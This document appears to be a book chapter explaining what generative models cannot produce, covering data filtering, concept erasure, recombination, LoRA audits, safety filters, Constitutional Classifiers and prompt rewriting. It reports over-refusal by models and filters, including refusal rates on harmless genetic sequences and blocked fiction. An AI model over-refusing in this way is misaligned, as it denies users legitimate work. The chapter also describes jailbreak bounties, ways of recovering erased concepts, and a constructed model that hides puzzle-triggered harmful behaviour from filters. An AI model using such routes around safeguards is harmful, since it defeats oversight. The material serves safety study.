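A model that gives fewer wrong answers will also give less varied ones. To separate this effect from other losses of diversity, Karouzos and colleagues used tasks with checkable answers and measured diversity both among all outputs and among only the correct ones. On MBPP, a set of short programming problems, 38% of the loss remained among correct programs, so most of it came from faulty programs disappearing. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as a word limit, 83% of the loss remained, so training had mostly reduced variety among acceptable answers.

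On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the base model solved 56% on a single attempt and the final Think model solved 93%. With 16 attempts per problem, all the models solved between 94% and 97%. Training made correct answers much more likely, but the base model could already produce nearly all of them, which is consistent with training reweighting the existing distribution.

Creative writing has no answer key, so it is harder to tell useful narrowing from harmful narrowing. A language-model judge preferred the trained Olmo models' stories to the base model's more than 97% of the time. But 16 stories from the trained models were only about as varied as 2.6 completely different stories, compared with 6.9 for the base model. The trained models' stories were more alike even though they used a wider vocabulary. Someone who wants one good bedtime story is better off with the trained model,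 but a teacher who needs 30 different story openings for a class may have to ask for all 30 in one prompt.

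## What a model cannot produce because of its training data or later erasure

Preference training usually makes an unwanted answer less likely but still possible, so another prompt may bring it back. To remove the answer, the developer changes the training data or the trained weights so that the model lacks what it needs to produce it.

Suppose a user wants a shop's seven-digit telephone number. A model that learned the number, but was later trained not to give it out, might produce it once in a thousand tries under one prompt and every time under another. A model that never saw the number could still produce it by chance, but the probability is about one in ten million under any prompt that contains no information about the number, and the user wouldn't recognise it as correct. If the number was missing from the training data or later erased, the information has to come from outside the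 model, for example from the prompt or a web search.

### Filtering the training data

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested the effect of filtering training data. They trained language models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch, some on a full collection of text and some on a filtered version. The filter targeted biology that is harmless in itself but closely related to knowledge about biological weapons.

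A program searched every document for terms from a blocklist and kept those with fewer than two, about 92% of the collection. In the stricter version of the filter, the researchers dropped all the others. In the milder version, a small classifier checked the flagged documents during the last stage of training and restored the harmless ones. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training, and each model trained on 550 billion tokens of text.

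The researchers then gave the models a public multiple-choice test on the filtered topics. Always choosing the longest of the four answers scores 46% on this test, compared with 25% for random guessing, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the options alone. They also made a version in which the model never saw the options side by side, and the filtered models did no better than chance on it. The filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered model on general knowledge, common sense and reading.

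The missing knowledge was also hard to put back. The filtered models resisted 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens of text on the missing topics, more than ten times as much as the best safeguards added after training could withstand. The difference was even clearer with unrelated Wikipedia text, which quickly undid the safeguards added after training. This suggests that those models still had the knowledge. The filtered models did not regain it, as one would expect, since the articles didn't contain the missing facts.

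However, the filtered models could still use the information when they were given it. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions with another language model's help and put a passage containing the answer before each one. The filtered models did well because filtering had removed facts but not their ability to understand a passage. Circuit breaking, a kind of later training that disrupts a model's internal processing of a topic, did stop models from using the passages. No defence withstood further training and supplied passages together.

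O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that 10,000 steps isn't much in absolute terms. They expect good training text to be harder to get, since the data and questions behind the test cost over $200,000 to make. Their models were also small, had no chat training, and were tested only on questions with fixed answers.

Filtering also seems to work better for some kinds of output than others. In earlier experiments, models trained without toxic text were sometimes easier to prompt into bad behaviour than unfiltered ones. O'Brien and colleagues suspect that filtering works for precise facts, which come from a small share of documents, but not for tendencies such as rudeness, which require no particular facts.

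Even for facts, removal is a matter of degree. In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) used medicine as a harmless stand-in and filtered single tokens instead of whole documents. One reason to filter tokens is that a model can learn a lot from small fragments. For example, GPT-2 picked up some French from phrases scattered through English documents.

The largest filtered model, with 1.8 billion weights, predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with one seven-thousandth of the computing power. When whole documents were filtered instead, the factor was about 30. Both factors grew with the size of the model. On two medical exams the filtered models scored near chance, and one answer described bone cysts as "a type of bacteria", though some traces of medical knowledge remained. Their knowledge of biology suffered slightly,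 but their knowledge of other subjects did not noticeably decline.

Stable Diffusion 2.0 was an early example of the side effects of filtering training data. Stability AI released the image model in November 2022 after filtering out sexual images. The filter also removed many harmless pictures of people. Users complained about how the model drew people, and the company loosened the filter for version 2.1 a few weeks later.

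### Erasing a concept from finished weights

Training a large model again is expensive, so researchers have looked for ways to erase a concept from a model that already has it. Suppose a developer wants an image generator to stop drawing churches. One method starts by training a copy of the model to draw churches more readily. If W stands for the original weights and W_church for those of the copy, the difference W_church − W is roughly the direction in which the weights move as the model gets better at churches. The developer then moves the original weights the opposite way:

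W_new = W − λ(W_church − W)

The positive number λ sets the strength of the erasure. Other methods change only the layers through which the prompt guides the picture, so that "church" guides it toward something else.

*When Are Concepts Erased From Diffusion Models?* (Lu, Kriplani and colleagues, 2025) compared seven erasure methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, using ten kinds of object and three art styles. For every method, a classifier found the erased concept in fewer than 5% of the pictures made with ordinary prompts. This doesn't show that the concept is gone, because an image generator draws a coherent picture even when the prompt is nonsense. If a prompt for a church produces a picture without one, the model may have lost the concept or may only steer away from it.

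Lu and colleagues call the first case destruction-based removal and the second guidance-based avoidance. They looked for signs of each in the models' pictures as the erasure became stronger. With the methods they class as destructive, the pictures tended to settle on one neighbouring concept, as if the prompt still guided the model in the same way but its knowledge of churches was gone. With avoidance, the pictures became more varied, like those the model makes without a prompt.

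Researchers could recover some erased concepts, especially from models that had only learned to avoid them. The methods that removed a concept more thoroughly also did more damage to the model's ability to depict other things. When the researchers prompted for unrelated things, a classifier recognised them in 75% of the pictures after the gentlest method and 52% after the harshest.

Avoidance and destruction don't separate cleanly as categories, since some erasure methods looked thorough on one test and superficial on another. It is also unclear what a perfect erasure would leave behind. Lu and colleagues ask, for example, whether erasing Van Gogh's style should also affect Edvard Munch's. The difference between avoidance and destruction matters a great deal to anyone who can access the weights, though someone who types ordinary prompts may never notice it.

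### A green zebra

An image model's training data may include zebras and green objects but no green zebras, even though nobody removed them. Whether the model can draw a green zebra depends on whether it has learned colour and animal as separate things that it can recombine.

In *Emergence of Hidden Capabilities*, Park, Okawa and colleagues (2024) trained small diffusion models on large red circles, large blue circles and small red circles, and asked them for small blue circles, which were not in the training data. Early in training, the models drew something close to one of the three kinds they were trained on. After about 8,000 training steps, some of the five runs drew small blue circles almost every time, but others never learned to.

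However, all five runs could produce small blue circles by about step 6,000 if the researchers either strengthened the signal for "blue" inside the model or entered an exaggerated colour value in place of the ordinary one. Ordinary prompts began to work some 2,000 steps later, and in some runs they never did.

Pushing the model toward blue doesn't by itself explain the result, because the same push failed earlier in training, so the model must have learned something in between. The researchers also took the part that processes the prompt from a finished model and put it into unfinished ones. These models began to draw small blue circles at about the same point in training as when the push began to work. This suggests that later training mostly taught the model to connect the request with an ability it already had.

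The pattern also appeared in photographs of celebrities. A model trained without images of women in hats didn't draw them from ordinary prompts within two million training steps, but it could when the researchers adjusted its internal values. Park and colleagues suggest that such hidden abilities are common in generative models. Their evidence comes mostly from images of coloured shapes, so this remains a hypothesis for commercial systems.

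Some failures may come from what captions leave out. People rarely write "red strawberry", because strawberries are usually red, so a model may learn redness as part of what a strawberry is. Park and colleagues show an image generator that drew a red strawberry when they asked for a yellow one. To imitate this, they hid the word "red" in a growing share of the captions for red triangles. As the share rose, the model's response to a request for a blue triangle changed from blue to purple to red. A request for a green zebra could fail for the same reason, since few captions mention that a zebra is black and white.

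### How far recombination goes

A model can produce a missing combination more easily when it is the only one missing than when it is one of many. *When Do Diffusion Models learn to Generate Multiple Objects?*, a 2026 study of scenes with several objects, found that accuracy on unseen combinations fell quickly as researchers held out more of them or used fewer training pictures. Attributes such as colour were the easiest to recombine, counts were harder, and spatial relations were hardest. By that ranking, a green zebra should be easier to generate than a zebra to the left of a piano, if both are new to the model.

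Sethi, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Do Diffusion Models Learn to Generalize Basic Visual Skills?*, found that the number of different combinations in the training data mattered more than the number of pictures. Training on pictures of green horses and purple zebras would then help a model produce a green zebra more than training on another million pictures of ordinary zebras.

They also tested values outside anything in the training data, which is a different problem from recombining familiar ones. The models drew simple shapes on a canvas of 64 by 64 pixels:

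| Property | Values in training | Values tested outside that range | Accuracy outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| Radius of a circle | 5 to 20 pixels | 1 to 4 and 21 to 30 pixels | 51.5% |
| Position | A central square | At least 4 pixels outside it | 29.7% |
| Direction of an arrow | 45° to 315° | The remaining angles | 68.0% |
| Number of circles | 2 to 7 | 0, 1, 8 and 9 | 52.5% |

On values from the training data, accuracy was 100% for all four properties. Circles were reliable up to a radius of 24 pixels and failed from 27. Training on eight times as many pictures made no clear difference outside the training range. Results for arrows depended heavily on the random seed used for training. Of ten models that differed only in their seed, four handled every new angle and three failed badly near 0°, the angle furthest from the training data. Models with the same training data can therefore differ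 in what they can produce.

*Catastrophic Compositional Generation*, also from 2026, concludes that standard diffusion models fundamentally struggle to compose concepts into something unlike their training data. This claim covers only models that have ordinary training and combine concepts only during generation. The paper suggests that models working on a compressed version of the picture, as many commercial ones do, may do better. Sethi and colleagues found no such advantage for new sizes, positions and angles. Their models that worked on compressed pictures did much worse by default, though part of the gap for new sizes may have come from using few tokens per picture.

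These were small models trained on simple shapes. A commercial generator has learned from far more combinations, so it can probably draw a green zebra. But the picture wouldn't prove that the model had made a new combination, because hardly anyone outside the company can check whether the training data already contained green zebras.

Recombination makes it harder for a developer to remove an output. Deleting every picture of a green zebra from the training data may not stop the model from producing one if pictures of other zebras and green objects remain. Deleting all zebra pictures would probably work better, but it would also remove the model's ability to produce ordinary zebras.

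### Weights that anyone can download

A company that runs a model on its own servers can put filters around it. Many image models, however, are available as files that people run on their own computers. Yuan, Ma and colleagues (2025) point out in *What Lurks Within?* that the safety filters on these models are often optional, and users can switch them off after downloading. The developer can't recall the downloaded copies. Removing what a model has learned matters most for these models, because it is the one safeguard that is part of the weights.

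Users can also add concepts to a downloaded model. The usual method, low-rank adaptation (LoRA), keeps the original weights W fixed and learns a small correction BA, so the new weights are W′ = W + BA. B and A are narrow matrices with far fewer numbers than W. For Stable Diffusion 1.5, the correction takes up about 25 megabytes, while the whole model takes up about 5 gigabytes. So even if a developer has completely removed a cartoon character, someone else can train a correction on pictures of the character and share it.

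Yuan and colleagues collected the descriptions of 100,200 LoRA models on Civitai, a model-sharing site. Most descriptions didn't give the words that trigger the concept the model had been trained to add, and some triggers were invented words such as "ohwx". Anyone who checks such a model with ordinary prompts can easily miss what it has learned.

### Auditing a model without prompting it

Yuan and colleagues therefore developed an audit that examines how a model removes noise and generates no pictures. To find out whether a shared model has learned to draw Pikachu, an auditor needs a few pictures of Pikachu and the base model from which the shared one was made. The auditor adds noise to the pictures, has both models predict that noise, and compares their errors:

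average of ‖ε_shared − ε‖² − ‖ε_base − ε‖²

Here ε is the noise that the auditor added, and the other two symbols are the models' predictions. If the shared model has learned Pikachu, it should predict the noise in these pictures better than the base model does, so the difference should be lower than for unrelated pictures. A program learns the usual range of differences from the unrelated pictures and flags any concept whose difference falls outside that range.

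The auditor doesn't know the right prompt, but this matters less in the later steps of noise removal, where the prompt has little influence. In the earlier steps, where it has more influence, the audit uses the base model's versions of the layers that connect words to the picture.

On models the researchers had trained themselves, the audit was right 92% of the time for both celebrities and cartoon characters. The best methods that searched for prompts and then examined the resulting pictures reached 75% and 77%. On 690 models from Civitai, the audit was right 93% to 97% of the time, depending on the category.

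The model had learned half the concepts in those tests, unlike in a search through a large site. For the celebrity models on Civitai, the audit found 93% of the learned concepts and wrongly flagged about 5% of the others. If one in 100 models had learned a certain celebrity, an audit of 100,000 models would flag about 930 correctly and 5,100 wrongly. Only about 15% of the flagged models would have learned that celebrity, so the site would still need a second check.

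The audit also assumes that nobody has tried to hide the concept. Yuan and colleagues tested only one LoRA correction at a time, although users often combine several. Because the audit measures what a shared model has learned beyond its base model, it may miss a character that the base model could already draw.

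## What filters take out of reach

Unlike concept erasure, which changes the model itself, a filter blocks some requests or outputs and leaves the weights unchanged. The model can still produce everything it could before, but some of it no longer reaches the user.

Input filters check prompts, and output filters check results. Output filters for text sometimes run while the model is still writing. Most of these filters are classifiers, neural networks that score how likely a text or picture is to break the platform's rules. The platform sets a threshold and blocks whatever scores above it.

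A filter can miss forbidden content, or it can raise a false alarm and block permitted content, which users experience as over-blocking. Lowering the threshold for blocking reduces misses but increases false alarms. To reduce both at once, the platform needs a better classifier, or it has to give the classifier more information, such as the whole conversation instead of one message.

### Tries with and without a filter

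Suppose the platform in the toy system adds an output filter that passes 5% of D, which the platform forbids, and 98% of C, which the user wants. If the model produces a given kind of output with probability p on each try and the filter passes a fraction a of those outputs, the user sees one with probability ap and needs 1/(ap) tries on average.

| | C, no filter | C, with filter | D, no filter | D, with filter |
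|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt 1 | 101 | 103 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| Prompt 2 | 20.4 | 20.8 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| Prompt 3 | 1.7 | 1.7 | 5 | 100 |

D takes 20 times as many tries as before, while C takes about the same number. An input filter can't hold back D and leave C almost unaffected, because prompt 3 is the best prompt for getting either one. If the filter blocked prompt 3, D would take at least 1,000 tries, but C would take 20.4 instead of 1.7.

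The calculation assumes that the filter's errors are random and equally likely for any C or D, but real errors are often systematic. If the 2% of C that the filter blocks are all the medical drawings in C, someone who wants a medical drawing will never get one, and other users will notice nothing.

If the filter never blocks A or B, a user who kept trying prompt 3 until D appeared would also trigger about 20 blocks on average. The platform could notice that many blocks on one account and act before the user succeeded.

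### How many blocks are correct

Suppose a platform receives a million requests, of which 1,000 (0.1%) are forbidden. If its filter blocks 95% of the forbidden requests and 1% of the others, it blocks 950 requests correctly and 9,990 wrongly, so only about 9% of its blocks are correct.

In general, if π is the share of requests that are forbidden, d the detection rate and f the false-alarm rate, the share of blocks that are correct is

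πd / (πd + (1 − π)f)

If 10% of requests were forbidden, 91% of the requests the same filter blocked would be forbidden ones. A test set with many forbidden requests can therefore make a filter look much more precise than it will be in ordinary use. If only 0.1% of requests were forbidden, the false-alarm rate would have to be below 0.1% for even half the blocks to be correct.

Platforms often combine filters, and two filters catch more than one if they miss different things. In OpenAI's test of Images 2.0, described at the start, the check on prompts missed 23% of the forbidden pictures and the check on finished pictures missed 13%. If those misses had been independent, both checks would have missed about 20 of the 685 pictures. Both missed 27, so their misses overlapped somewhat, but together they still let through far fewer pictures than either would have alone. Combining filters can also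 block more harmless requests. Two filters that each wrongly block 1% of them can together block up to 2%.

### Proofs that some models can't be filtered from outside

Better classifiers reduce both errors, but there may be a limit to how much they can. Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment*, proved that some models defeat every sufficiently fast input filter. They published a revised version at the ICLR conference as *Computational Barriers to Filtering for AI Alignment* (2026).

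The proof depends on time-lock puzzles. Anyone can create such a puzzle quickly, but solving it takes a set number of steps that nobody can run in parallel. In the classic version, the maker multiplies two secret prime numbers p and q to get n, and publishes n with another number r. The solution is the remainder of r^(2^t) after division by n. As far as anyone knows, a person without p and q has to start with r and square t times in a row. The maker can take a shortcut by replacing the exponent 2^t with its remainder after division by (p − 1)(q − 1).

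With p = 7, q = 11, r = 2 and t = 10, the maker divides 2¹⁰ = 1,024 by 60, gets a remainder of 4 and computes 2⁴ = 16. Everyone else starts with 2 and squares ten times, dividing by 77 and keeping the remainder each time, and also gets 16. Real puzzles use enormous primes and a much larger t. Nobody has proved that no other shortcut exists, so the theorem assumes that none does.

Ball and colleagues show that, for any varied source of innocent prompts, some model M′ can be made to produce harmful output with prompts that no input filter much faster than M′ can tell from the innocent ones. The harmful prompts contain a disguised puzzle, and M′ is built to solve it and act on the solution. A fast filter that could recognise these prompts could also tell the disguised puzzle from random noise without solving it, which the assumption rules out.

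The 2025 version also covers slower filters, whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the input's length. The result for these filters requires M′ to cooperate with the malicious user. In one variant, they share a secret key, and the proof assumes only that one-way functions exist, meaning functions that are easy to compute but hard to reverse. In another, the user relies on the model's public key, and the proof assumes that public-key encryption exists.

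The theorem for output filters is stronger in one respect, because it holds even if the filter takes more time than the model. For any model M, Ball and colleagues construct a second model and a measure of harm. The second model's outputs are harmful by that measure, but no efficient filter can distinguish them from M's harmless outputs. The measure represents what eventually happens in the world, so computing it can take far longer than any filter has.

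That assumption makes the output theorem irrelevant to many everyday rules. Ball and colleagues accept that an output filter is trivial to build when harm is easy to recognise. If D is a picture that any moderator would spot, their theorem gives no reason to expect the filter to fail. The theorem fits cases like a long business plan whose damage only becomes clear once people carry it out.

### How far the proofs apply

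The input theorem shows that there is a model fast filters can't guard, but not that ChatGPT or any other ordinary model is like that. Ball and colleagues concede in the 2025 version that their constructed model may behave in a contrived way, but they argue that a filter designed without access to the weights has to work for every model. They also note that attacks which once looked artificial have caused real losses, such as the theft of more than $60 million from Ethereum smart contracts in 2016.

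This reply is persuasive for a regulator who must check a company's model from outside. It's weaker for a platform that trained its own model and has no reason to suspect a hidden puzzle-solver in it, although nobody can yet read a large model's weights well enough to rule one out.

It is realistic to assume that the filter has far less computing power than the model. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a processor for language models, describes how Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI screen traffic and finds that they made nearly every design choice to save time and money. OpenAI, for example, uses small classifiers to decide what a slower reasoning model should examine. The input theorem would not apply to a filter as large as the model, but such a filter would make every answer much more expensive.

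A filter can need less computation if it uses the model's internal values. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe a filter for Anthropic's Claude models that begins with a linear probe. The probe takes the numbers the model computes while processing each token, multiplies each by a learned weight and adds the results to get a score. For an open Google model with 27 billion weights, they estimate that such a probe needs about 377,000 operations per token. A separate classifier with 4 billion weights would need about 8 billion operations per token, over 20,000 times as many.

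The probe needs little compute because the model has already done most of the computation. The theorems cover filters outside the model, so they don't apply to the probe. A filter's small size is therefore no longer enough to show that it must fail, though this doesn't prove that a probe would detect what a model like M′ is doing.

A platform may also accept a low rate of forbidden outputs instead of none. When the harm depends on how many people see an output, as with violent pictures in a children's app, making such outputs 20 times rarer helps a lot even if some prompts are undetectable. A low rate is less reassuring when a single output could do great damage, because a determined user will look for prompts that get past the filter.

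### Filters that judge one output at a time

*LLM Censorship* (Glukhov, Shumailov and colleagues, 2023) starts from Rice's theorem, a result in computer science which implies that no procedure can decide, for every possible program, whether its behaviour is of a permitted kind. The researchers acknowledge that the theorem doesn't strictly apply to real computers, whose memory is limited, but the practical problem is familiar from computer virus detection.

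Their other argument is that permitted outputs can be combined into a forbidden one. The meaning of a complicated text depends on its parts and on how they fit together. A filter that checks one output at a time can check each part, but not how someone will later combine them.

The argument applies even to a filter that judges every individual output correctly. The more of the plan the user must supply, the less the model contributes and the less the argument matters. Glukhov and colleagues point out that a model allowed to output single letters gives no new information to someone who must already know the forbidden text to put the letters in order. When the model contributes substantially, they recommend treating the problem as one of computer security, by limiting who may use a system and monitoring what users do across requests.

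### What Anthropic measured

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Constitutional Classifiers*, tested filters meant to stop Claude from helping with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They began with a "constitution", a list in ordinary language of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. For chemistry, it permits explanations of high-school chemistry and forbids help with acquiring restricted chemicals. A language model then wrote examples of both kinds, and the researchers trained the filters on them. They found the permitted categories essential for keeping false alarms down.

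Researchers invited 405 people to attack a prototype filter and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, a single method that works on most questions in a field. About 183 people actively took part, spending an estimated total of more than 3,000 hours. Nobody got answers to all ten test questions with even half the detail that an unguarded model gives. One report seemed to succeed, but only because a software mistake let through up to 128 tokens after the filter had flagged an answer.

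The prototype achieved this by refusing about 44% of ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, far too much for a product. An improved version refused about 1.74%. Another version, which covered only chemical weapons, raised refusals by 0.38 percentage points in a sample of 5,000 conversations, a net increase of 19 refused conversations.

The researchers also tested a sample of the attackers' prompts, of which 16% succeeded against a model without safety training and 14% against the ordinary model. An input filter reduced the success rate to 2%, and input and output filters together reduced it to 0.5%. The filters stopped far more of these prompts than the safety training did.

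Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that in automated tests of the chemical-weapons version, the attack success rate fell from 86% to 4.4%. The starting rates in the automated and human tests differ so much because the automated test included only attempts that worked on a model without safety training. The human attackers had often changed the meaning of the question, so even an unguarded model's answer scored too low to count as a success.

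Sharma and colleagues also estimate how likely a partly successful attacker would be to get all the correct answers that a multi-step project requires. They assume a 60% chance of a detailed answer at each step, based on their most successful attacker. If the steps are independent, the chance of getting detailed answers at all ten steps of a project is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. With a universal jailbreak, the steps would not be independent, since whatever worked on one question would probably work on the next. The researchers therefore concentrated on preventing universal jailbreaks.

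### A cheaper successor

The 2025 classifiers added 23.7% to the cost of computing each answer. The newer system in *Constitutional Classifiers++* works in two stages. The probe watches every exchange and passes about 5.5% of the traffic to a classifier that reads both the request and the answer. The system then combines the two scores:

z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

A false alarm in the first stage only adds some computation, so the probe can raise many false alarms. Fewer than one in 100 of the exchanges it sends to the next stage end in a refusal. Combining the probe's score with the classifier's also helps because the two tend to make different mistakes.

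Cunningham and colleagues compared the final system with three others. A high-risk vulnerability is an attack that gets a system to answer more than five of eight test questions with at least half the detail an unguarded model gives.

| System | Added computing cost (older design = 100) | High-risk vulnerabilities found | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate input and output classifiers (older design) | 100 | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.073% |
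| One classifier for the whole exchange | 150 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and classifier | 3.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

The saving in cost is the clearest result. Anthropic puts the extra computing at roughly 1% if the system guards Claude Opus 4.

The improvement in security is less certain. At the older design's rate, 198,000 attempts would have found 3.7 vulnerabilities on average, with about a 12% chance of finding one or none. The researchers also changed the test questions and the rewards during testing. Nobody found a universal jailbreak for the final system in over 1,700 hours, but specialists outside the bounty programme found some for the system in the third row, using automated tools and considerable effort.

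Anthropic says that refusals fell by 87%, from 0.38% to 0.05%, but the 0.38% comes from the earlier study, which measured refusals differently. In the comparison above, the older design refused 0.073%, so the drop is only about a third, and the two intermediate systems refused less than the final one. The 0.05% comes from a month-long shadow deployment on real traffic, which recorded what the filter would have done without affecting users. That figure includes any correct refusals, so the false-alarm rate over all queries is at most 0.05%.

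An average false-alarm rate of 0.05% would be very good for most users, but both studies report more false alarms on scientific questions. Sharma and colleagues found the increase more noticeable for chemistry, and Cunningham and colleagues found that their probe flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the separate classifiers did. If one query in 100 were about chemistry and every false alarm fell on those queries, a 0.05% average would mean that 5% of chemistry questions were refused.

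### More filtering effort, smaller gains

In their July 2026 paper, Dutt and colleagues tested whether more effort could drive the rate of harmful outputs to zero. Their filters don't block anything. For each prompt, the simplest one asks the model for up to q answers, scores them by the risky words they contain and shows the answer with the lowest score. The prompts came from a public set of unsafe requests and from the researchers' own cybersecurity scenarios. The share of displayed answers labelled harmful fell as q rose:

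| Model | 1 answer | Up to 16 answers | Up to 64 answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2, 3 billion weights | 42% | 28% | 26% |
| Nemotron Super, 70 billion | 31% | 18% | 15% |
| Nemotron 3 Super, 120 billion | 24% | 12% | 9% |

Dutt and colleagues describe this as a harm floor above zero. The smallest model's rate does seem to have nearly levelled off, but the largest model's rate fell by another quarter between 16 and 64 answers, so its floor could be well below 9%.

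If every answer from the smallest model had an independent 42% chance of being harmful, and the filter always picked a harmless answer when there was one, choosing from 16 answers would give a harmful result on about one prompt in a million. The measured rate was 28%, so at least one of these assumptions must be wrong. On some prompts, nearly all the model's answers may count as harmful, or the filter may often pick a harmful answer when a harmless one is available.

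It's hard to tell which, because a program assigned the labels by looking for signs such as step-by-step instructions and exploit terminology. A harmless security lesson could be labeled harmful, and a dangerous answer in plain words could be labeled safe. The filter's score also relies on keywords. The researchers acknowledge that they used no human ratings and don't treat the floors as definitive lower limits. Their "white-box" filter adds rules about length and apparent confidence to the keyword score but, despite its name, doesn't read the model's internal values.

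The result also assumes the filter must show one of the model's answers. Preference training leaves unwanted answers with a nonzero probability, so some will always be available to show. If the filter could refuse when every candidate looked bad, it would let through fewer harmful answers but raise more false alarms. A filter that refused everything would have a harm rate of zero.

### Harmless requests that filters block

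Developers use over-blocking benchmarks, collections of harmless requests that a filter might mistake for forbidden ones. Sharma and colleagues chose the thresholds that caught the most jailbreaks while raising refusals on one such benchmark, OR-Bench, by no more than 5 percentage points, with separate limits for ordinary conversations. Two companies could use the same classifier and refuse very different numbers of harmless requests, depending on where they set these limits.

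*BioFirewall* (2026), which proposes a way to screen genetic designs by AI agents, reports how often three Claude models refused to deal with genetic sequences at all:

| Model | Refused toxin sequences | Refused harmless sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.8% | 37.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 76.4% | 6.6% |

Opus 4.8 refused nearly as many toxins as Sonnet 5 with less than a fifth of the false alarms, so a high detection rate doesn't require so much over-blocking. Haiku 4.5 had no false alarms in this sense because it never refused to engage.

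If one sequence in 1,000 were a toxin, Sonnet 5 would refuse about 450 harmless sequences for every toxin it refused, and Opus 4.8 about 86. A refusal can come from the model's own training or from a filter around it, and these rates don't distinguish between the two. A biologist with a harmless sequence is refused either way, but the developer would have to know the source to decide whether to change the training or the filter.

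Refusal rates also provide little information about which ordinary tasks filters disrupt. Researchers at the University of Chicago read the published policies of 14 generative tools and more than 1,000 Reddit posts about how such tools moderate content. Users generally reported that the tools blocked obviously malicious material, such as scams and explicit pictures. But fiction writers complained that the tools blocked violence in historical and fantasy stories, and artists ran into blocks over words with more than one meaning.

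Users also reported that identical requests had different outcomes. The filter may be inconsistent, but a new seed also gives a different picture for the same prompt, and an output filter may reasonably pass one picture and block the other. Users can't easily tell which explanation is right, especially when the message is as generic as many of those in the posts.

Reddit posts can't show how common over-blocking is, because people whose harmless requests were just refused are more likely to write about it than people who haven't had that happen. But the posts do describe effects that a platform's logs would miss. One user described being afraid of setting off arbitrary warnings and then not using the tool at all. Refusal rates don't include requests that people never send, so over-blocking may put more out of reach than those rates indicate.

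The Chicago researchers recommend clearer explanations, better ways to appeal, and warnings instead of outright blocks where possible. They also want platforms to publish their lists of banned terms. Platforms have a reason to resist publishing the lists, which would help people who want forbidden outputs as well as novelists, but that objection hardly applies to faster appeals.

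## What changes when the platform rewrites the prompt

When a platform rewrites a prompt, the user still gets a picture and may never learn that it came from different words, whereas a user whose request is blocked by a filter usually knows that something went wrong.

DALL-E 3, which OpenAI released in October 2023, is a well-documented case. Willison (2023) pointed out in *Now add a walrus* that people using it in ChatGPT couldn't prompt the image model directly. They wrote to GPT-4, the language model behind the chat, and GPT-4 wrote the prompts.

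### Training on long captions

Captions from the internet often leave out the background, the number of objects or their colours. *Improving Image Generation with Better Captions* (Betker, Goh and colleagues) describes how OpenAI dealt with this by training a separate model to write long, detailed captions for the training pictures. DALL-E 3 learned from a mixture of 95% machine-written captions and 5% original ones. In the paper's tests, models trained on such captions followed descriptions better.

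A model trained this way works best with prompts that resemble its captions, and text like "a bird scaring a scarecrow" was rare in its training. The researchers therefore instructed GPT-4 to expand prompts to 15 to 80 words before the model received them. GPT-4 turned the scarecrow prompt into a description of a large bird swooping over a sunlit field while a scarecrow in a straw hat appears to tremble.

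The test of prompt rewriting used DrawBench, a set of prompts that image generators often get wrong. A version of GPT-4 that can read images judged whether each picture matched the original prompt, even when the image model had received a longer, rewritten one.

| Image model | Correct with original prompts | Correct with lengthened prompts |
|---|---|---|
| DALL-E 3 | 70.4% | 81.0% |
| DALL-E 2 | 49.0% | 52.4% |
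| Stable Diffusion XL | 46.9% | 51.1% |

For DALL-E 3, rewriting removed more than a third of the failures. The other two models gained much less, as one would expect if the long training captions explain part of the benefit. Betker and colleagues found the automatic judge no better than chance on some tasks, such as counting objects. Still, these results are good evidence that a rewriter can bring a picture closer to what a user asked for in a short prompt.

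Researchers haven't settled how much of the training text should be machine-written. Lai, Saveris and colleagues (2025) write in *Revisit Large-Scale Image-Caption Data in Pre-training Multimodal Foundation Models* that it is unclear whether rewritten captions can fully replace the original web text. A model trained on more short human captions would presumably depend less on a prompt rewriter, but it might also follow long descriptions less well.

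### Names, brands and the people in the picture

OpenAI also used the rewriter to apply its rules. According to the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), ChatGPT removed the names of public figures and described branded objects in generic terms. In a request for LeBron James as a jockey in the Kentucky Derby, it replaced his name with "a professional basketball player" and left the rest of the prompt unchanged.

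The company tested the whole system on 500 prompts from early users that were likely to produce public figures. ChatGPT refused 33.8% of them, and the image component refused another 29.0%. Public figures appeared in 0.7% of cases, and the remaining 36.5% produced pictures without one. Some of those users had presumably asked for a particular person and received an anonymous substitute, but many of the prompts didn't name anyone, so the test doesn't show how often this happened.

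Prompt rewriting was also meant to vary the people shown. In the early trial, most people in DALL-E 3's pictures looked white, young and female. Brookings' *Rendering misrepresentation* cites a Bloomberg analysis of another generator, Stable Diffusion, which rarely drew women as doctors, lawyers or judges.

A rewriter can change such patterns without retraining the model. Suppose a model draws a woman 5% of the time when asked for "a doctor" and 98% of the time when asked for "a woman doctor". If the rewriter adds "woman" to half of the plain requests, the share of women becomes

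0.5 × 0.98 + 0.5 × 0.05 = 0.515

The model could already draw female doctors, and any user could have asked for one by adding "female" to the prompt. When the platform rewrites prompts, it changes the result for users who leave that word out.

Deciding when to add something is harder. OpenAI wanted to add attributes only when a prompt left the people in it unspecified, but early versions added too much. One rewritten prompt about tiny potato kings placed a middle-aged Filipino man and a young white woman with freckles among the potato citizens. Added words can also affect more than the person they describe. When OpenAI added "Japanese" to a description of an elderly man reading in a park, the blurred background changed too.

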